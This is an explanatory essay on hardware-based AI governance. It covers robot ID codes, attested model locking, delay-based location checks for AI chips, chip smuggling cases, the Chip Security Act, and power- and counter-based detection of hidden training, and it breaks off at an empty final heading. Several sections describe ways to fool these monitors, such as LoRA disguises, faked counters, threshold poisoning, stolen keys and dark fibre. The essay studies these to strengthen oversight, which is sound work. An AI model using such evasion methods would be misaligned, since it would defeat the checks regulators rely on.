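A robot is much easier to number than an agent because it has a body. Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* reports that a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a platform on 22 May 2026 for tracking humanoid robots from development to recycling. An accompanying specification gives every robot a 29-character code. The scheme covers two-legged, human-shaped robots, according to Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*, so it presumably excludes robot dogs and factory arms.

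Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the position of each field, and People's Daily Online's *人型ロボットに「統一ID」が導入* (2026) explains what the fields are for.

| Characters | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country | Shows the robot's origin and helps with tracing it across borders |
| 3–6 | Manufacturer | Identifies the firm responsible |
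| 7–12 | Product model | Indicates the type of robot and its technical features |
| 13–29 | Serial number | Distinguishes the robot from others of the same model |

Several reports call this a 29-digit code, but *China Wants Humanoid Robots to Carry IDs as Mass Production Nears* (Ticong, 2026) says it combines numerals and letters.

None of the code's four fields describes the robot's software or condition. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* claims that the code captures the robot's AI capability level and software training history, but that information would have to be in the platform's records, which the code points to. The platform also tracks maintenance, working environments, joint wear, battery degradation and precision of movement, according to The Next Web. Ticong reports that the platform would receive live operating data, so it could warn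 of worn parts before a robot fails, and that the owner of a second-hand robot could look up its service history.

The specification covers some cases in which the link between a robot and its code breaks. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, says that a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation, and must rebind the code to the robot and retest it. Before recycling a robot, its handlers must erase its data and release every binding. The reported rules do not mention a change of AI model, although a new model could alter a robot's behaviour far more than a new knee joint could.

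At its launch the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, across over 200 product models from more than 100 firms. Unitree, a leading manufacturer, has connected all its machines, according to 周. But China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and expected to make over 100,000 in the full year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The register would have to more than triple to cover a single year's production. The first 28,000 codes may also be provisional, because Ticong had reported that official numbering would wait for national standards, and Beijing Daily wrote in June as if numbering had not yet begun.

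It is unclear whether the code is compulsory. CGTN, the state broadcaster, reports a rule of "no code, no market access", under which firms must register every humanoid robot that they sell or deploy in China. Manufacturers would also have to recall robots with common defects, and nobody could refurbish and resell scrapped ones. However, 周 describes more than 30 leading manufacturers signing agreements to promote the system, and presents large-scale adoption as the step that would turn the written standard into industry practice. On 2 December, the ministry said that it would seek comments on a plan for a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. The standard would require each robot to have a unique, tamper-proof identifier, and there would be little reason to propose this if an existing law already required one. Most likely, the code binds the firms that have joined, and other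 firms have no legal duty to follow it yet.

The two-character country field in China's humanoid robot ID allows for exports, but Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* doubts that foreign governments would adopt a scheme that gave the Chinese state continuous access to robots' data.

### A serial number and a secret key

Anyone who can read China's robot code can also copy it, as with a car's number plate. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes a passer-by scanning a robot's "ID card" with a phone to see its maker, model and production date. The scan retrieves the details registered under that code, but it does not prove that the robot is the one in the register, since someone could have put the same code on a different machine. Officials describe the code as unchangeable, but it may still be easy to duplicate. The register might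 reveal a duplicate if the same code appeared in two cities at once, provided that both machines reported their location.

A device with a secret key, such as an AI chip, can prove its identity by signing a random number from the verifier, because an impostor without the key cannot produce that signature.

A manufacturer could combine the two by fitting each robot with a secure chip whose certificate states the robot's 29-character code. The chip could also sign the robot's operating logs, which would help in the disputes that the Chinese scheme is supposed to settle. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, told 周 that without real-time, trustworthy data it is hard to tell whether the user or a defect caused an accident. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit has a motive to edit the logs, and a serial number would not prevent this. Reports on the Chinese code do not mention a secret key,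 though the "tamper-proof identifier" proposed in December could mean either a key or a number engraved somewhere hard to reach.

Even a key proves only the identity of the chip. Someone could move the chip to another robot, or leave it in place and replace the parts around it. For recalls and most accident investigations, a serial number is probably good enough, as it is for cars. A key is worth the extra cost when somebody has a reason to lie about a robot's identity.

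### Locking a model to approved hardware

A model cannot carry a physical serial number, but its owner can withhold the parameters from any machine that has not passed attestation. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a working prototype that the start-up built with the institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. In the prototype, a "custodian" owns a valuable model and a "borrower" wants to run it on its own premises, but the custodian does not trust the borrower with the parameters.

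The custodian sends the borrower a server with an Intel processor that supports SGX, a type of trusted execution environment. The server arrives without the model. When it starts, its protected area, or enclave, contacts the custodian and attests that it is genuine and has loaded the agreed program. In the same exchange, the two sides agree on an encryption key that the borrower cannot extract. The custodian sends the model's parameters, encrypted with that key, only after this exchange. The enclave decrypts them and runs the model internally, so the borrower's users can submit queries and receive results, but nobody at the borrower's site can copy the parameters.

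The custodian also limits the number of queries. The enclave checks the remaining allowance before each query and refuses all requests if the custodian shuts down its own server. Mithril Security compares the arrangement to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and e-books.

This design links the model to the device almost as a by-product. The custodian knows which version it sent and which enclave received it, and no other machine can decrypt that transmission. The borrower has to go back to the custodian for a new version or a replacement server, so the record stays up to date. The custodian still needs a contract or an identity check to know who the borrower is.

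The prototype ran COVIDNet, a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that is tiny by current standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says the prototype was not necessarily ready for use, because of the performance of Intel's general-purpose processors and because certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Nvidia's confidential GPUs can apply the same method to much larger models, but the physical attacks of 2025 show that the security problem remains. The Future of Life Institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies this way. An ally would have the servers in its own buildings, and if it extracted the parameters once, it would have an ordinary file that it could copy and run anywhere.

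The lock cannot control parameters that a developer has already published, because it works only if unapproved machines never receive a readable copy. A published file also cannot check what machine it is on or contact the developer.

Controlling a published model through hardware would require restricting the chips rather than the model, for example by making them refuse certain models. A list of banned models would be easy to evade, because changing a single parameter gives the file a new hash. Allowing only approved models would block the altered copies, but also every harmless model that nobody had reviewed, such as one a student had just trained.

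## Checking where AI chips are

A government that restricts AI chips by country has to know where the chips are after they are sold. The United States has limited exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The best-known technical remedy is delay-based location verification, in which a server at a known place sends a challenge to a chip and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

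### The smuggling cases

Smugglers usually ship chips through a third country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how a shell company or distributor in Malaysia, for example, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. He says a shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, according to TRT World. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

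The scale of chip smuggling is disputed. C4ADS, an American non-profit, analysed trade records from 2022 to 2025 and traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That figure is far below the other estimates, but C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In October 2026 Nvidia called the known smuggling insignificant next to the computing capacity China already has. In December 2026 Huang acknowledged to members of Congress that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, though he did not specify Nvidia's, according to a congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national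 security* (2026).

A case involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, revived the debate in Congress. The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed smuggled the chips, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department barred it from buying advanced American technology without a licence. Both departments say Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, testified that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, some of which had reportedly turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nobody has proved this allegation, but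 a reliable record of where the chips were would have made it much easier to settle.

### Timing a signed reply

A delay-based check is an attestation exchange with a clock added. A "landmark" server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed reply takes to come back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time limits how far away the chip can be:

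distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds, which allows 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary glass fibre, so the chip would be at most 1,000 km away. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,500 km. The larger limit is safer because part of the route might use radio links, which carry signals at almost the vacuum speed of light.

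The result is an upper bound on the chip's distance because other delays also slow the reply. Cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds might be in the next building on a busy network, but it cannot be 2,000 km away. If it answers a server in Singapore that quickly, it cannot be in mainland China, because the nearest part is roughly 2,200 km away and the round trip would take almost 15 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

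A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km of Singapore, which covers all of Malaysia and much of China. Since delays can only widen this radius, the server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. Each millisecond less shrinks the radius by 150 km. If every reply is slow, the verifier cannot tell a smuggled chip from one with a poor connection and has to investigate some other way.

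A smuggler cannot use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in China, because the computer lacks the chip's key. The computer could forward the number it receives to the real chip, but the reply would then take at least as long as a signal takes to travel to China and back.

GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out the delay-based method, which is less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

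### Why one server is not enough

One server can only place a chip within a circle around that server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds could be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Bangkok or Ho Chi Minh City, so a regulator could not use the reply to confirm that a chip licensed only for Malaysia was there. If a second server, in Kuala Lumpur, received a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 km of that city. That would rule out Bangkok and Vietnam, but not all of the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

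*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this reasoning to rented GPUs. The verifier draws a circle around each server and finds the area where all the circles overlap. If a cloud company claims that a GPU is outside that area, the claim is false. The test cannot distinguish between two places inside the area.

The method also relies on knowing where the servers are. Of the 169 measuring points that responded in the paper's test, one recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. Its operator had probably registered the wrong location. The method discards such a result by looking for the area that agrees with the most measurements.

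Timing a chip's replies is typically precise enough only to identify the country it is in, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), although a landmark very close to the chip can locate it much more precisely. A chip could also deliberately delay its replies so that the verifier learns only that the chip is in a permitted region. This protects the owner's privacy without weakening the check, because extra delay cannot make a chip look closer than it is.

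Most export rules require knowing only which country a chip is in, but this is hard to confirm near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply from the chip in less than a millisecond to rule out a site just across the border, which leaves the chip very little time to sign the reply.

### Tests on real chips

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, they used ordinary servers rented from Google, which suggests that a landmark network would not need much new equipment. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype successful but "rudimentary". Neither account reports how closely the prototype located the chip or how often it was wrong. The demonstration is good evidence that a real AI chip can complete the exchange, but it provides little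 evidence of how well a worldwide system would work.

O'Gara and colleagues list several open problems. Network conditions vary by location, and nobody has established what accuracy is feasible in and around the countries that export controls target. Engineers would also have to extend the method to millions of chips and protect the landmarks from attackers who flood them with traffic. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so an outside landmark could not reach them.

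False alarms could overwhelm a small agency. If a million chips each reported once a day and one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, investigators would have 1,000 failures to explain every day. Repeating the check would eliminate most false alarms caused by temporary network faults, but not those caused by a permanently slow connection.

### How an owner could cheat

An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by slowing its replies or sending them on a detour. This hides the chip's location but does not prove that it is somewhere it is allowed to be. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that smugglers could use "dark fibre" (private cable capacity) to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be elsewhere.

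Whether that would work depends on how the verifier converts time into distance. Suppose it bases its estimates on normal internet traffic and accepts any reply to Singapore under 30 milliseconds as coming from Southeast Asia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a direct fibre line could cut the reply time to 26 milliseconds, and the chip would pass. If the verifier instead uses the speed of light, no cable can beat the limit, but this stricter rule produces more inconclusive results and needs more landmarks close to the chips.

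Attackers could also take over a landmark server and have it report false times. With several independent landmarks, the false times would not match those from the other servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a central register that records each chip's site.

Stealing the chip's key is probably the most damaging attack. The attacker could put the key in an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer every challenge quickly and correctly while the GPU worked in China. Location verification therefore shares the weaknesses of attestation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* makes the same point, noting that stronger physical protection of the key would make the location result much more trustworthy.

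Timed checks also miss chips that nobody has switched on. Avellar and Grunewald say the method cannot detect diversion during shipping, which is when much smuggling takes place. This is a bit too pessimistic if a register exists. If a chip should have started work in Johor by June and has never reported, investigators would have a reason to look for it, although by then it might have been in China for months.

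A correct location also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU that stays where its export licence requires. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented overseas chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The Commerce Department issued rules in November 2026 to limit such rentals, but a location check cannot enforce them.

### Inspections, declarations and returned chips

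Officials could check where chips are without timing anything. Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that they think the Commerce Department, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forge the documents |
| Visiting the site | High | Display dummy servers |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | Stage or generate the video |
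| Asking for random chips to be sent in | High | Put the serial number on another chip |
| Timing a signed reply | High | Steal the chip's key |

IAPS published both this comparison and the original proposal for timed checks, so its high rating of the method deserves some caution. However, the paper openly discusses the method's weaknesses and recommends timed checks for routine monitoring, with inspectors sent when something looks wrong.

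Site inspections are the most familiar way to check where chips are, but a determined smuggler can deceive an inspector. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators shipped the real servers to China, then filled a site with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors should test whether the equipment works, and that attestation from a running chip would be stronger evidence than a label. Inspectors also need an accurate list of which chips should be there.

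Video inspections are cheaper. An auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code to show that the video is live. Someone could still use AI to generate convincing video of a data centre in real time, so the paper recommends cameras that sign their footage, with each camera in view of another.

Random return requests would not require officials to travel. The department would pick a serial number from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so removing a few more would not be very disruptive. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

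Sworn declarations are the weakest evidence, since the government learns only what the company chooses to write. The threat of prosecution can still deter an established firm from lying, but it matters much less to a shell company that plans to disappear.

Timed checks appear to be the cheapest of the main options. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. According to Infobae, the paper found that having chips signal their location cost less than inspections or sworn declarations. Although a declaration costs almost nothing to sign, somebody has to count the chips first for it to be reliable.

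IAPS's figures make the low cost plausible. It estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. These estimates exclude the cost of investigating failed checks, which could be much larger if false alarms are common.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, already does part of this job. It helps data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends telemetry, including power use and temperature, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the service provides an inventory, health checks and alerts, and uses attestation to check the GPUs' integrity.

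The program can read data but cannot control the GPU. Nvidia therefore could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip, as Tom's Hardware points out. The program works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but includes attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). This means Nvidia has to trust the customer's server more with Hopper chips.

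When Nvidia was developing the software in 2025, an official said it would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the current tool in similar terms. But TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how it will verify locations during audits, so it is unclear whether the tool enforces a strict speed-of-light limit or makes a looser estimate that a faster cable could defeat.

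Installation was originally voluntary. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first congressional hearing, Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. They would use Fleet Intelligence in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would visit customers' sites after delivery.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number of chips estimated to have been smuggled into China in two years. Most of the GPUs it covers presumably belong to customers who volunteered, and smugglers are unlikely to volunteer.

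The new requirement could reach less willing customers, but Nvidia has given no deadline. It also has not said how it will enforce the rule or what penalties customers would face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A customer who wanted to hide a chip could remove the program from its server. Nvidia would notice only if it kept track of which chips should be reporting and followed up when one stopped. The arrangement also leaves Nvidia in charge of monitoring its own customers, which is awkward while Congress is investigating how closely it watched Megaspeed.

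### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members introduced a matching bill on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips, using methods feasible at the time.

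A July 2025 draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives gave companies more options than timed checks: it would also accept regular site audits, or certificates from American-based firms that they still controlled all their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provided the money. In June, an amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) called for an assessment of which mechanisms would detect smuggling effectively at a reasonable cost.

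The act then moved with minimal changes from the Senate's defence bill into the text that congressional leaders cleared in early December. Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Exporters may therefore be able to comply by keeping a verified count of their chips, without using landmark servers.

Licence holders would also have to report credible evidence that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering, according to PolicyRisk's summary of an earlier version of the bill. The bill does not require continuous tracking to an exact address. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the 2025 draft excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and deferred study of measures such as slowing chips down.

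As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. But the White House had not endorsed it, and administrations often lobby for changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House backing, to remove a different chip bill from that year's defence package.

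### Whether the technology is ready

Chip companies have opposed the act since it appeared. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before it imposed any requirement. In March 2026 the SIA wrote that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable.

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors and a former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives gave him a different answer in private. When he discussed the technical details with them, their reaction was essentially "yes, of course we can do it". Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Infobae reports that he did not ask why the company had not adopted tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

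The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since required some customers to use Fleet Intelligence and promoted it as a way to combat smuggling, so it can hardly argue that locating a chip is impossible.

The industry has a stronger argument when it calls the technology untested. Nobody has published results from millions of chips, or from a trial in which the owners were trying to cheat. The Action Fund replies that this is a catch-22, because companies oppose deploying the technology until it is proven to work at global scale. Regulators could reasonably begin with a limited rollout, covering newly exported chips in a few high-risk countries, and treat a failed check as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of guilt.

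It is harder to judge whether a 180-day deadline is realistic. It would not be if the chips needed major design changes, which take two to three years. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's documentation shows that its chips already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimates that a firmware-based system could be ready in as little as six months, which would still take the whole 180 days.

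The act's flexibility weakens the industry's case, since exporters could use inspections instead if timed checks proved unreliable. It also creates a risk for the act's supporters, because if the Commerce Department accepted paper inventories, exporters could comply without giving the government any independent evidence of where their chips were.

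## Monitoring what a deployed system does

A chip in a permitted country can still be used for forbidden work, so a regulator may also want to know what it is computing. Five kinds of signal could help, listed here from least to most revealing: power and load, the number of operations performed, traffic between chips, hashes of the loaded model, and the system's inputs and outputs. The more revealing signals also expose more of the owner's business and the users' lives, so designers of monitoring schemes usually try to rely on the less revealing ones.

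### From power readings to conversations

An inspector can put a power meter on a chip's supply cable, on a rack of servers or where electricity enters the building. The chip also has counters for power, temperature, memory use and how busy it is, the kind of data Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects. These readings show whether the machines are working and roughly how hard. They don't reliably show how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could declare a job, run it more efficiently than the inspector expects and use the saved energy for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this effect on Nvidia's A100 GPUs and concluded that power readings alone put only a loose limit on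 the amount of hidden computing. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared work under known conditions.

Counters inside the chip can tally operations directly. O'Gara and colleagues call this "compute accounting" when the chip signs the totals. It is useful for rules that depend on a total, such as the EU AI Act's extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly the speed of an H100), would reach that total in about 12 days. Developers currently report these figures themselves, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU has no independent technical way to check them. The H100 already has suitable counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure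 versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a secure total does not show what the operations were for, and an owner can keep each total low by dividing the work among several data centres.

Network cards, switches and the chips themselves can measure the data passing between chips. When many chips train a model together, groups of them process different examples and then share the resulting corrections to the parameters, whereas chips answering separate users' questions have no corrections to share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, treats this as the main difference between the two kinds of traffic, but warns that advances in training across distant sites may make it ineffective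 for telling them apart. Traffic can also show how many chips are working together, but a switch or network card detects only the devices connected to it, so somebody has to piece together the layout of the whole cluster.

An attested program can hash a model's parameters as the machine loads them. If the hash is on an approved list, the inspector knows which model is present, but not whether anyone is using it or for what purpose.

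Finally, the host's software can record what users type, what the model replies and, for an agent, which tools it calls. These records are the only signal that directly shows what people ask the system to do. They do not show what people do with the answers, and a question about the symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning could come from a doctor or a poisoner. They are also the most intrusive signal, and data-protection law limits who may collect them.

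### Telling training from everyday use

Many proposed rules would let an operator run a model but restrict training. A licence might forbid a customer from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, or a treaty might ban large training runs while allowing existing services to continue. An inspector would have to tell whether a system is training a model or only running one, preferably without seeing any code.

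Training affects a chip's power use in ways that can be measured. To answer a question, a chip runs data forward through the model, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as processing it. The optimiser update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power briefly drops. Chips in a large training cluster go through these steps together, typically about once a second, so the power use of the whole building rises and falls with them. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3.1.

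*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, but cautions that the result may not hold for the largest models. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Four studies have since done so. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari read nine built-in counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used the same type of probe and chip but a different detection method. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson,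 Baker and Graham simulated a meter for a whole data centre.

| Study | Signal | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters | 98.2% of classifications correct | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU | 97% of classifications correct | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one GPU | At least 99.9% of training samples detected | At least 99.9% detected |
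| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | As few as 27% of five-minute periods detected, but at least 87% of day-long runs |

The hardest disguise for both classifiers to detect used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. The operator mixes occasional LoRA updates into ordinary use, so the drop in power is short and infrequent. Gargiulo and Kulp caught most of these cases with a rule that detects the drop itself. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. Once the researchers had trained the classifier on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

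The owner's software reads the built-in counters, so the owner could fake the readings or replay those from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the hardware protects the counters, signs the readings and attests the monitoring software. An outside probe avoids this problem because the inspector owns it, but somebody has to fit it and stop the operator from interfering with it. For cases where the inspector trusts neither the computer nor the GPU, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing computations on the GPU to see whether other work is slowing them down.

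Kimpson's detector learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so the inspector does not have to predict every disguise. It caught all 188 training episodes hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But at that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator can also defeat the detector by secretly training while the inspector records the declared work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss every instance of one disguise, and nothing in its behaviour on declared work revealed the problem.

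The data-centre figures need even more caution because they come from simulated power readings, and any other load that rises and falls about once a second could set off the detector. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model to the same standard.

The evidence is most encouraging for large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs. The evidence is weaker for small jobs on a single chip, yet a customer could use LoRA on one GPU to strip the safeguards from a modest-sized model.

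### Harmful use of a permitted model

The less revealing signals are almost useless for detecting an operator who never trains anything and uses an approved model for a harmful purpose. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters. It performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 1,000-token reply takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a fifth of a second on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ a second. Instructions for making a nerve agent take about as many operations as a bread recipe of the same length. The chip's power use and traffic would also be practically the same, and the model's hash would be identical.

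The volume of use gives a little more information about whether a system is being misused. A fraudster who sends a million scam messages needs far more computing power than one who sends ten, but a retailer answering a million customers needs as much. An agent that breaks into a company's network may make no more calls to its model than one that tests the network with the company's permission.

Very detailed hardware measurements can reveal the content of conversations. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model processed it. But collecting such records amounts to reading the conversations, so this kind of monitoring would lose the privacy that makes hardware signals attractive.

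To monitor what a deployed system does, a person or a program has to examine its inputs and outputs. Companies that host models can do this with automatic filters, but an outsider cannot easily confirm that the filters are running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem how to ensure that safety filters are attached to deployed models.

### How a private audit works

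In a private audit, an agreed checking program runs inside a trusted execution environment and releases only its verdict. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for safety tests. Developers do not want to hand over their parameters, and auditors do not want to hand over their test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them. The protocol lets each side keep its secrets:

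1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the checking program and the test questions.
2. A server starts a fresh trusted execution environment, which creates an encryption key and produces an attestation report. The developer and the auditor both check the report.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the program and questions, all encrypted so that only the environment can read them.
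4. The environment takes a hash of each item and runs the tests.
5. It signs a single overall result together with the hashes and publishes them in a public log.
6. When somebody later uses the model, another trusted execution environment compares the model's hash with the log and refuses to run a model that does not match.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors because the Amazon technology it used did not support GPUs. The test used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which produced about two tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The compressed model scored 51 per cent on a knowledge test, against 59 per cent for the uncompressed one, so an audit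 of a compressed model is only an approximate guide to the original.

To monitor everyday use, the checking program would read live conversations instead of test questions. A regulator might learn that three of the day's 40,000 conversations met its definition of weapons development, without seeing any of the others. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already designed private AI services around trusted execution environments and put them into production, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run a large model entirely inside such environments, because of memory limits and slowdowns, but this looks too pessimistic, at least for everyday use. Frequent updates are a harder problem, since a developer that changes its model every week would need a new safety audit every week.

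### What a private audit can miss

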